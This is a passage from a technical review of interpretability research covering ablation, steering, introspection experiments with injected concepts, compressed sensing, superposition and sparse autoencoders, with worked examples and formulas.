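The choice of replacement value can change the conclusions drawn about a circuit. *Through the Looking Glass* reports a test that kept only the components in a circuit and replaced everything else. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled activations. Zeros made the circuit look better because they also removed components that normally suppress the answer. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed slightly specialised for the kind of input used to find them, but only under resample ablation. The advantage disappeared with zeros, and with means it was not statistically significant in any model. By contrast, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged weights instead of activations.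 Replacing the weights with zero or with their overall mean gave nearly the same results because that mean was close to zero.

### Do neurons with clear labels matter more?

A neuron that responds only to dogs is easier to label than one that responds a little to everything, and it's tempting to assume that it also matters more. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with an index adapted from neuroscience:

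selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is a unit's average activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 8 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 0.6. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error grew. They chose zero because, in their networks, inserting the mean did more damage.

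A unit's selectivity hardly predicted its importance. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a small network that classified handwritten digits and −0.428 in a network trained on small photographs, where more selective units tended to matter less. In a larger ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues also found that heavy reliance on single units was a sign of poor generalisation. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster as units were removed.

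Leavitt and Morcos's *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews later studies, which disagreed about the details. One study confirmed the result for single units but found that selectivity seemed helpful when researchers removed many units together. Another found that removing a selective unit lowered accuracy on particular classes, though not always the class the unit preferred. Gains on other classes could hide this loss when accuracy was averaged over all classes.

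Leavitt and Morcos also penalised class selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, the results showed that networks do not need to learn it and that it sometimes impairs them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) again found that, in a fully trained network, removing selective neurons did less damage than removing random ones.

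This is good evidence against treating an easy label as a sign of importance, but only when the label is a class. A curve detector would score low on this index because curves occur in every class, and Morcos and colleagues did not test selectivity for features like curves.

### When either of two pathways is enough

One reason why removing a single unit may do little is overdetermination, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines as several causal pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Suppose a classifier has one pathway that detects dogs' faces and another that detects fur, and its score for "dog" is

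score = max(face, fur).

For a photograph that shows both a face and fur, face = 1 and fur = 1, so the score is max(1, 1) = 1. If we lesion only the face pathway, the score is max(0, 1) = 1. If we lesion only the fur pathway, it is max(1, 0) = 1. The score drops to 0 only if we lesion both. Each lesion alone makes its pathway look irrelevant, although the two pathways together produce the whole score.

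The problem also arises in the philosophy of causation. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) bases causal interpretability on David Lewis's account, in which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have occurred without it. By that test, the "dog" answer depends on neither pathway.

Researchers can look for such cases by ablating components in pairs. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that removing two neurons together often does more damage than the two separate removals combined, a sign of redundancy. But the number of combinations to test grows quickly with group size. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

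### The hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that language models also compensate actively for damage. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a person played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. Its total effect is the change in that score when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, ablation did less harm than the direct effect predicted, whereas it should have done at least as much if later layers simply built on earlier ones.

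To see why, they ablated one layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured the direct effects of the later layers again. In one example, after they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, the heads in layer 20 contributed more. Some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's score. So if a middle layer contributed 10 points to the score, removing it would lower the score by only about 3.

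In the dog example, both pathways are active from the start, and a recording would reveal them. A backup whose contribution grows only after an ablation is harder to find, because neither a recording of the intact network nor a single lesion shows its full importance. The network also compensates within one run, without any change to its weights, whereas recovery after brain damage can take weeks or months of relearning.

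Researchers who had seen backup attention heads in an earlier model suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found backup behavior in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They conjecture that parts of a network sometimes fail during ordinary training, which would also encourage redundancy, but they did not test this.

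Some of the apparent repair may be normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote, even without any intervention. The correction is stronger when the earlier layer contributes more. If we remove that earlier layer, the next one has less to cancel, so the removal has a smaller net effect even though no backup has taken over. A small effect from an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

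### Stimulation and steering

Neuroscientists can also add neural activity. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome passed weak currents through small groups of motion-sensitive cells while monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The monkeys' answers shifted towards the direction those cells preferred. The experiment showed that extra activity in the cells was enough to change their judgments.

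The counterpart in a network is steering, which means adding a direction to its activations:

h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the original activation, α sets the strength of the steering, and v is often the difference between the network's average activations on texts with and without a concept. Steering can reveal pathways that single lesions miss. In the dog classifier, for example, switching on the fur pathway for a photograph of an empty room raises the score from 0 to 1.

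A successful intervention shows that adding v is enough to produce the behaviour for that prompt, layer and strength. The network may normally produce the behaviour in some other way, just as pushing a car moves it without using the engine. This is a greater concern at high strengths, which can take activations far outside their usual range. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering needs such strengths partly because the next layer removes part of the added vector.

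### Injected concepts

Steering lets researchers check a model's reports about itself, because they know what they added. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released in 2025, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 words by recording a model's activations when it was asked to talk about that word and subtracting the average for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word, named the concept correctly and gave a coherent answer. The report had to come first because the model could otherwise have inferred the concept from its own output.

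Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The production models reported no injections in 100 trials where nothing was injected. With only 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%, but that is far below 20%.

Several controls address simpler explanations. The vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions, as they would have if they made the model say "yes" to anything. The model also still detected 18% of injections when Lindsey invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing, so that it did not have to claim a detection to talk about the injected concept. Random vectors worked less well, with 9 detections in 100 trials even at a much higher strength. The ability was also fragile, as the model often missed weak injections, while strong ones made it ramble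 about the concept or produce garbled text.

Lindsey's definition of introspection also requires the report to come from an internal representation of the model's own state, which the experiments did not show directly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models may only notice that something is unusual. They added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's basic result but also labelled these trials as injections. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer, the models could not reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested, so Claude might do better. Lindsey found that Claude models could report an injected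 word and still copy out the unrelated sentence they were reading, which suggests that they don't simply mistake injections for text.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) combined stimulation with lesions to look for the mechanism in open models. Some features respond to an injection and suppress others that otherwise make the model answer "no". Ablating a direction associated with refusing requests raised one model's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. So the low detection rate partly reflects a trained reluctance to report injections. Before post-training, the same model reported injections about as often when there was none as when there was one.

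Detecting an injection and naming it relied on largely separate mechanisms. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's argument in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models can detect an anomaly without being able to identify the concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found a clear case of this in models that process both images and text. One such model, Qwen3-VL-8B, reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random ones, and it never reported an injection when there was none. But it named the right concept in only 3.3% of trials, compared with the 8.7% that steering produced when the model wasn't asked about its thoughts.

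## Compressed sensing: when hidden sparse signals can be recovered

### One equation with too many solutions

Ablation and steering require a researcher to first choose a component or direction. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, neurons are the wrong choice, and the right directions are unknown. Compressed sensing gave researchers a mathematical version of this problem and conditions under which it has a single solution.

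Let z be a list of n numbers that give the strength of each feature in an input, and let y be the d activations of a layer. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, write the relationship as

y = Wz,

where each column of W is the direction of one feature. When n is larger than d, there are more unknowns than equations. Suppose the features are "dog", "ball" and "car", with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a photograph produces the activations (1, 1). Then

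dog + car = 1 and ball + car = 1.

If "car" has strength t, the other two features both have strength 1 − t, and t can take any value. The solutions include (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). But if we know that only one feature is present, it must be "car", and the solution is (0, 0, 1). Knowing that z is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero, makes up for the missing equation.

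If the photograph showed a dog with a ball, the activations would still be (1, 1), and a search for the sparsest answer would wrongly return a car.

### From the visual cortex and the scanner

Sparse coding comes from the study of vision. Hubel and Wiesel had found that cells in early visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, and in 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to explain why. They took small patches of natural photographs and searched for a dictionary, a set of patterns that could rebuild every patch by adding up only a few of them. The patterns their program learned were mostly short edges at particular places and angles, much like the ones those cells respond to.

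A standard modern version of the method looks for the dictionary W and the lists z that minimise

Σᵢ ( ½‖yᵢ − Wzᵢ‖² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁ ),

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding each yᵢ, the second penalises the use of many patterns, and λ sets the balance. The program alternates between improving the z's with W fixed and improving W with the z's fixed. A cap on the length of W's columns prevents it from avoiding the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging W.

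Compressed sensing grew out of work that David Donoho, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao and others published around 2006. Engineers who use it typically already know W. A magnetic resonance scanner, for example, measures known weighted sums of an image, and taking fewer measurements shortens the scan. With only z unknown, mathematicians could prove when recovery succeeds. Interpretability researchers wanted that kind of guarantee, but like Olshausen and Field, they had to learn the dictionary W from data.

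Researchers applied sparse coding to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, well before they applied it to large language models. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) reviews some of this earlier work. In a 2015 study, people saw the top words for one dimension of an embedding mixed with an unrelated word, and had to pick out the unrelated one. They succeeded 57% of the time with the original embeddings and 71% with sparse versions. In a 2012 study, the success rate rose from 46% to 92% when sparse coding replaced an older way of compressing word statistics. Sparse codes were easier to interpret, but these tests could not establish whether they were the true components of the embeddings.

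### When sparsity leaves a single answer

A list is k-sparse if it has at most k non-zero entries. Every k-sparse z is recoverable only if W never turns two different k-sparse lists into the same y. The difference between two k-sparse lists has at most 2k non-zero entries, so W must not turn any 2k-sparse list into zeros unless the list is already all zeros. In the example, W passes this test for k = 1 because no two of the three directions are multiples of each other. It fails for k = 2 because the difference between "dog and ball" and "car" is (1, 1, −1), which W turns into (0, 0).

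The restricted isometry property is a stronger version of the same requirement. W has the property if, for every list h with at most 2k non-zero entries,

(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Wh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²,

with δ well below 1. W then roughly preserves the distance between any two k-sparse lists, so they cannot collide. Verifying this for a given large matrix is generally infeasible. But a matrix of random numbers has the property with high probability if

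d ≥ C · k log(n/k)

for some constant C. The logarithm makes this bound generous, since n can grow enormously while d grows slowly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the formula has the same form as the number of bits needed to specify which k of the n features are active.

Even if there is only one sparse answer, finding it may be impractical. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 features from a million, so a computer can't try them all. Basis pursuit instead picks the solution of y = Wz with the smallest ‖z‖₁, which standard optimisation programs can find efficiently. In the example, ‖z‖₁ is 2|1 − t| + |t|. It equals 2 for "dog and ball", 1.5 for the even mixture and 1 for "car", so basis pursuit picks "car". Candès proved in 2008 that if δ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, the method recovers every k-sparse list exactly without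 noise, and small amounts of noise cause only small errors.

### A million concepts in 4,096 dimensions

Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every input. A linear probe is much simpler because it reads a feature with one fixed weighted sum. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) therefore separate two claims that researchers had often treated as equivalent. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature directions, as in y = Wz. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activations recovers each feature to within a small error ε.

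The second is much more demanding because features interfere. Suppose every direction has length 1. If we read a feature by projecting y onto its direction, we also pick up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. The largest overlap between any two directions is called the coherence of W. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, and no arrangement of a million directions can bring the coherence below roughly that figure. With 100 active features, the total interference could therefore reach 1.56, more than the strength of a fully active feature. With k active features in d dimensions, this worst-case interference is about k/√d, so keeping it below ε requires d to be at least k²/ε². Garg and colleagues proved that other reading directions can't improve on this by much, because linear recovery of every k-sparse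 list needs on the order of (k²/log k) · log(n/k) dimensions.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues worked out both formulas for a million concepts with 100 active at once:

| Kind of recovery | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, such as basis pursuit | k log(n/k) | about 920 |
| Linear | (k²/log k) · log(n/k) | about 20,000 |

A typical language model has a hidden size of 4,096. By this estimate, a layer of that size could comfortably hold a set of concepts but would be far too small for linear probes to read them reliably.

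These numbers are only illustrative. Each assumes that an unknown constant equals 1, although the conclusion would still hold unless the first constant were above 4.4 or the second below 0.2. More seriously, the theorem behind the linear figure applies only when the permitted error exceeds √5 · k^1.5/√n, which is 2.2 here, while no feature's strength exceeds 1. So 20,000 is not a proven minimum for this case.

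The linear bound also covers the worst possible combination of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, requires only a high probability of success on any given combination. With random directions, much of the interference then cancels, so on the order of k log n dimensions are enough. The constants still matter. For a million concepts, 100 of them active, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions.

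A rough calculation shows why linear probes can nevertheless work well. Suppose a million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and 100 of them are active at strength 1. The reading for an absent feature then varies around 0 with a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16, while the reading for a present one centres on 1. A probe with a cut-off at 0.5 would almost always be right about any one feature chosen in advance. But if the same cut-off were applied to all million features, about 700 absent ones would pass it by chance, along with the 100 present ones.

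### From linear representation to superposition

All these results assume that y = Wz describes the network. This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that features correspond to directions and that a layer's activations are the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Early evidence came from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Klindt and colleagues tried something similar with images. They added an image network's representations of a dog photograph and a cat photograph, and the sum resembled its representation of a photograph of both animals. In ten further examples, such sums matched the combined image better than a baseline did, whereas adding the raw pixels gave no significant improvement.

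Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) add in *Toy Models of Superposition* that directions are a natural format for a network because the next layer can read them in a single step, which is the same reason that justifies linear probes. But Shi and colleagues cite studies in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts occupy several dimensions, so it is safer to claim that the hypothesis holds for many features than for all of them.

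The superposition hypothesis adds that n is larger than d. Polysemantic neurons suggest this but don't prove it. As Shi and colleagues point out, if two features lie along the axes of two neurons and we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, and there are still only two features in two dimensions.

### Watching superposition appear

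Elhage and colleagues wanted an example in which they knew the features, so they invented the data. Each of n artificial features was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze the features into d dimensions and then rebuild them:

y = Wz, ẑ = ReLU(Wᵀy + b).

ReLU(a) is max(0, a), the function many neurons apply. Wᵀ reads each feature along its own direction, and b is a list of learned constants. Training minimised the weighted sum of squared errors Σ Iᵢ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance assigned to feature i. A comparison model had no ReLU.

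The comparison model always kept the d most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, the result depended on sparsity. A network with five features and two dimensions assigned perpendicular directions to the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it arranged all five as a pentagon.

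The loss for inputs with a single feature at full strength explains the difference. Writing wᵢ for the direction of feature i, it is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)².

The first sum is the loss from representing features badly, and the second is the loss from interference. Without the ReLU, any overlap adds to the second sum, and storing an extra feature never lowers the total loss. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add no loss, and a slightly negative b also removes the interference from small positive overlaps.

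Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is present with probability p and has strength 1 when present. If their directions are 1 and −1, then y = z₁ − z₂, and the network estimates the features as ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). It makes a mistake only when both features are present, because they cancel and both estimates are zero. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p if the network stores one feature perfectly and always estimates the other as zero. For p = 0.1, the errors are 0.02 and 0.1. A linear estimate from y can explain at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

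Elhage and colleagues mapped where the change happens by training ten networks with two features and one dimension at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. The networks either dropped the second feature, stored it in superposition or gave it the whole dimension, and the boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp. They call this a phase change. It occurs because the loss curves for the different arrangements cross, so the best arrangement switches abruptly. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced many of the results. But the Redwood team found that the map looked quite different with other activation functions, and Tom McGrath of DeepMind showed that one of the transitions was gradual without the constants b.

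Compressed sensing also has sharp transitions between conditions where recovery almost always succeeds and conditions where it almost always fails. Elhage and colleagues found the parallel with their own transitions "suspicious" but could not establish a connection, because the transitions in compressed sensing concern the recovery of a whole list, while theirs concerned one feature at a time.

### Turning a recovery bound into a limit on features

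They did make direct use of the recovery bound. Engineers use it to find out how many measurements they need for a given signal. A network's width is already fixed, so Elhage and colleagues used the bound in reverse, to limit how many features the width can hold. If each feature is present with probability p = 1 − S, about k = pn features are active at once, and d ≥ C · k log(n/k) becomes

n ≤ d / (C · p log(1/p)).

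For a width of 4,096 and C = 1, this allows about 89,000 features if each appears in one of every 100 inputs, 4.4 million if each appears in one of every 10,000, and 300 million if each appears in one of every million.

If each feature's chance of appearing, p, stays fixed, doubling the width only doubles the limit on features. The limit can grow exponentially, as the number of nearly perpendicular directions does, only if the number of active features stays constant as the total grows. With p fixed, adding features means that more are active at once, which increases interference. Elhage and colleagues considered this good news for eliminating superposition, although the same formula allows a great deal of it when features are rare.

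The proof treats the small network as a recovery algorithm. It assumes that W has the restricted isometry property and that the network rebuilds every sparse input with a small error. The trained networks often violated the second assumption because they ignored unimportant features. The bound therefore limits only how many features a network can recover accurately together, and it depends on an unknown constant.

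### What did not carry over

An engineer chooses W and knows it, while a network learns W and an outsider has to infer it. That is difficult because, for any invertible matrix M,

Wz = (WM)(M⁻¹z),

so a different dictionary with different features produces exactly the same activations. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, since M⁻¹z usually has many non-zero entries. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, classical results do identify the dictionary if the data are sparse and varied enough. But these are conditions on z, which nobody can observe in a language model.

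Training also doesn't necessarily produce the well-separated directions that an engineer would choose. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions because each then helps a network to read the other. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) found in *Superposition Without Interference?* that the dictionaries sparse autoencoders learn don't become nearly perpendicular by themselves either. Even good separation doesn't guarantee that the features can be recovered. Three directions at 120 degrees to one another are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, yet they add up to zero, so an input with all three features at equal strength looks the same as an input with none.

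Sparsity was built into the toy data but is an assumption for real networks. Elhage and colleagues defend it by noting that most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King, and that language models contain information about people whose names surely appear less than once in a million tokens. This is convincing for named people but less so for properties such as the language of a text or the grammatical role of a word, some of which are always present. In the worked comparison, if 1,000 of the million concepts were active instead of 100, even the nonlinear formula would give about 6,900 dimensions, more than the 4,096 available.

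Finally, a network does not need to recover all of z. It can ignore features that hardly affect its loss, and its next layer can read the rest only through weighted sums and a simple nonlinearity. Garg and colleagues show that adding a constant and an activation function to a linear probe does not greatly increase the number of features it can read in the worst case. The ReLU helped so much in the toy models because those models were trained to minimize average error, and the feature combinations on which it fails were rare.

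A network also has to compute new features, which compressed sensing does not address. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features, and the networks shared neurons among the features when the features were sparse. But computing features this way appears to take more neurons than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit about networks that must be able to report, for any chosen list of feature pairs, whether both features in each pair are present. A layer of width d can store a number of features exponential in d, but a network of that width and fixed depth can compute only about d²/log d of these outputs.

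### A new standard for features

Despite these gaps, the theory changed what researchers looked for. Elhage and colleagues called any method that can list all of a network's features a "solution to superposition". They wanted such a list for safety, because a researcher could use it to try to show that no feature related to deception takes part in certain circuits. One approach was to train networks without superposition, which they expected to reduce performance a lot. Another, the one sparse autoencoders took, was to leave the network unchanged and find its dictionary of features afterwards. Elhage and colleagues described this as a fairly standard sparse coding problem on an enormous scale.

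By this standard, a real feature is a direction that is active on few inputs and whose strength can be recovered from the activations. This improved on labelling neurons by their strongest examples, because it doesn't depend on whether a person finds the examples coherent, and it allows for features nobody yet understands.

A claim that a feature is recoverable needs to specify the decoder and the accuracy, since basis pursuit may recover a feature that a linear probe misses. The direction that represents a feature can also differ from the direction used to read it, and Garg and colleagues constructed cases in which the two are almost perpendicular. And a network may never use the information that a researcher can recover from it. Shi and colleagues cite a result that a sufficiently wide layer with suitable random weights makes it possible to read, for every pair of sparse features, whether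 both are present, even though the layer is untrained.

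## Sparse autoencoders: what the borrowed theory no longer guarantees

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network. It turns each activation into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this version for an activation y:

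f = ReLU(E(y − c) + b)

ŷ = Df + c

The first line is the encoder, which computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary. The second line is the decoder. The columns of D are directions of length 1, and together they make up the learned dictionary. Training adjusts E, D and the constants b and c to minimise the average of

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

This is essentially the loss from sparse coding. The difference is that a fixed formula now has to supply the strengths f.

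Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores "dog", "ball" and "car" at 120 degrees to one another, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder E and decoder D both use these directions as their weights, and b and c are zero. A photograph of a dog produces the activation (2, 0). The encoder's three weighted sums are 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU turns them into f = (2, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies the dog direction by 2 and returns (2, 0), a perfect reconstruction.

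If the photograph shows a dog and a ball, each at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73). The weighted sums are 1, 1 and −2, so f = (1, 1, 0). The encoder finds the right features but at half their strength, because their directions partly cancel. Doubling its weights would correct the strengths here but make them wrong for the first photograph.

The penalty also favours underestimates of feature strength. For a feature with a true strength of 2 and λ = 0.4, the loss (2 − f)² + 0.4f is lowest at f = 1.8. Later designs control the number of active entries more directly. TopK keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero, while BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a strength counts as zero. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries of increasing size, in which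 the first entries must also rebuild the activation without the later ones.

### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

Elhage and colleagues had considered training networks without superposition, and their team at Anthropic tried this before turning to autoencoders. It failed because, unexpectedly, training can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, exactly one of which is present at a time. Each feature calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours a neuron that responds to two features.

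They then trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. One entry responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this entry was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron behaved similarly. Removing the entry's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is good evidence that the model used it, because they had fitted the autoencoder only to activations, not to the model's predictions. The dictionary for a second model, trained from a different random start, had a matching entry, with a correlation of 0.91.

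Bricken and colleagues chose examples like this one because a program can easily check whether text is in Arabic script. They had no satisfactory measure of success for a whole dictionary, so they relied on inspection, reconstruction error, how often entries were active, and tests on artificial data.

Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues had published similar results a few weeks earlier, and work on larger models soon followed. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) reports that OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4, Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and Google DeepMind released autoencoders for every layer of its Gemma 2 models.

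### The conditions that no longer hold

Compressed sensing guarantees recovery under conditions that a sparse autoencoder does not meet:

| Compressed sensing | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| The engineer knows the dictionary | Training has to find the dictionary |
| A solver searches for the sparsest list afresh for each input | One fixed encoder handles every input in a single pass |
| Directions overlap little, so no two sparse lists collide | The standard loss has no term that limits overlap |

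Statisticians call the single-pass approach amortised inference, because the heavy computation happens once, during training, and each later input needs little. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's answers and the best ones a solver could find.

Bricken and colleagues chose not to use a solver. They had tried several classical methods of dictionary learning, but autoencoders scaled more easily to billions of activations. They also worried that a solver might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself can't access, since the model's own layers perform simpler computations. An autoencoder's encoder closely resembles a layer of neurons, so on this view, the model's next layer may also miss a feature that the encoder misses. O'Neill and colleagues consider this limit on the encoder too severe, because a transformer's activations result from many rounds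 of computation.

### Why one pass cannot recover everything

Other weights could read these two photographs correctly, but no choice of weights gives exact readings for every photograph that shows one or two of the three features. O'Neill and colleagues proved that this limit applies to any encoder made of weighted sums followed by a ReLU, whenever there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together.

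Suppose such an encoder could read every allowed combination exactly. When only the ball is present, the encoder's reading for "dog" must be zero, so the weighted sum behind it must be zero or negative. When both are present, that sum is the dog's own strength plus the ball's contribution, and it must equal the dog's strength, so the ball must contribute exactly zero. The same reasoning applies to every pair, so each feature's weighted sum must ignore the other features. Three features would then need three independent weighted sums, but two dimensions allow only two.

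The theorem holds even where compressed sensing guarantees that a solver would succeed, but it only rules out exact recovery of every sparse combination in one pass. An encoder could still be approximately right, or right about most inputs. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) studied features that are either on or off and a readout that already has the true dictionary. They proved that if the directions are evenly spread and overlap little, one pass will with high probability identify which features are active, for up to about d/log n active features. The encoder in the example identified the dog and the ball correctly and got only their strengths wrong. The gap may not matter much to a researcher who only wants to know whether a feature is present.

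O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features, 3 of them active, in 8 dimensions. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true and recovered feature strengths. In this test, a better solver helped only when the dictionary was good. With the true dictionary, a solver did best and the standard encoder worst. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, a solver run on the autoencoder's dictionary scored about the same as the autoencoder's own encoder. Classical sparse coding, which alternates between solving for the strengths and improving the dictionary, scored over 10% higher.

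O'Neill and colleagues also trained three kinds of encoder on GPT-2 and tested how well a language model could predict, from a short description of an entry, where that entry would be active. An encoder with an extra layer had a median score of 0.83. The standard encoder and an iterative solver both scored about 0.6, although the researchers suspect they had tuned the solver badly. More accurate inference may therefore produce more interpretable entries, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

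### When the dictionary is wrong

Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the two possible faults, a bad encoder and a bad dictionary. They generated activations from known sparse features and withheld some combinations from training. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, while the test paired feature 1 with feature 3. An encoder that had learned to detect feature 1 partly from the presence of feature 2 would fail on this test.

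A standard solver with the true dictionary succeeded at every size tested, from 50 to 10,000 features. On familiar combinations of features, the feature strengths it estimated had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true ones. On new combinations, a classifier using its output was about 97% accurate. When the same solver was given a dictionary learned by an autoencoder, it did hardly better than the autoencoder's encoder, even when it started from the encoder's answer. Many of the learned directions were wrong, and a solver can only describe an activation in terms of the directions it has.

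Classical dictionary learning was better on small problems. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, about 1,000 training examples raised the correlation between its estimated feature strengths and the true ones from 0.5 to 0.98, whereas extra data did not close the gap for autoencoders. But with 10,000 features, the classical method's correlation fell to about 0.3, so finding the dictionary at scale was a problem for the older method too. The true dictionary for Gemma-2-2B is unknown, so the researchers could compare the methods there only by how well their outputs supported text classification, and the differences were small.

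A wrong direction can also minimise the loss. In the example, a dog and a ball, each at strength 2, together add 4 to ‖f‖₁. But their sum has length 2, so a single entry pointing in that direction would rebuild the same activation and add only 2. If dogs and balls always appeared together in the training photographs, the loss would be lower with one "dog and ball" entry than with two separate entries. No solver could use that dictionary to recognise a dog without a ball.

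Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, worked out what such a loss implies in general. Dorrell assumed a perfect solver, so the results follow from the loss and not from weakness in the encoder. One result is that, in an optimal dictionary, no entry is active only when another is. This rules out an entry for "animal" alongside an entry for "dog" that adds detail, because "dog" would be active only when "animal" was. The dictionary may instead contain an entry for dogs and another for the remaining animals.

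Researchers had observed this kind of splitting in practice. An entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate entries for digits, letters and other cases in a larger dictionary. The loss would produce this split even if the language model had a general concept of base64, so the split doesn't show that the model lacks one. Dorrell also found that real autoencoders satisfy the conditions on their training data but increasingly violate them on data from more distant sources, so a dictionary partly describes the data it was trained on.

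### Good scores without the right features

On a real network, researchers can't compare a learned dictionary with the true one, so they judge it by indirect measures. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those measures can detect a bad dictionary.

They began with artificial data in which 3,200 features had random directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 were active at a time. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders with the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active entries. The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

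1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations).

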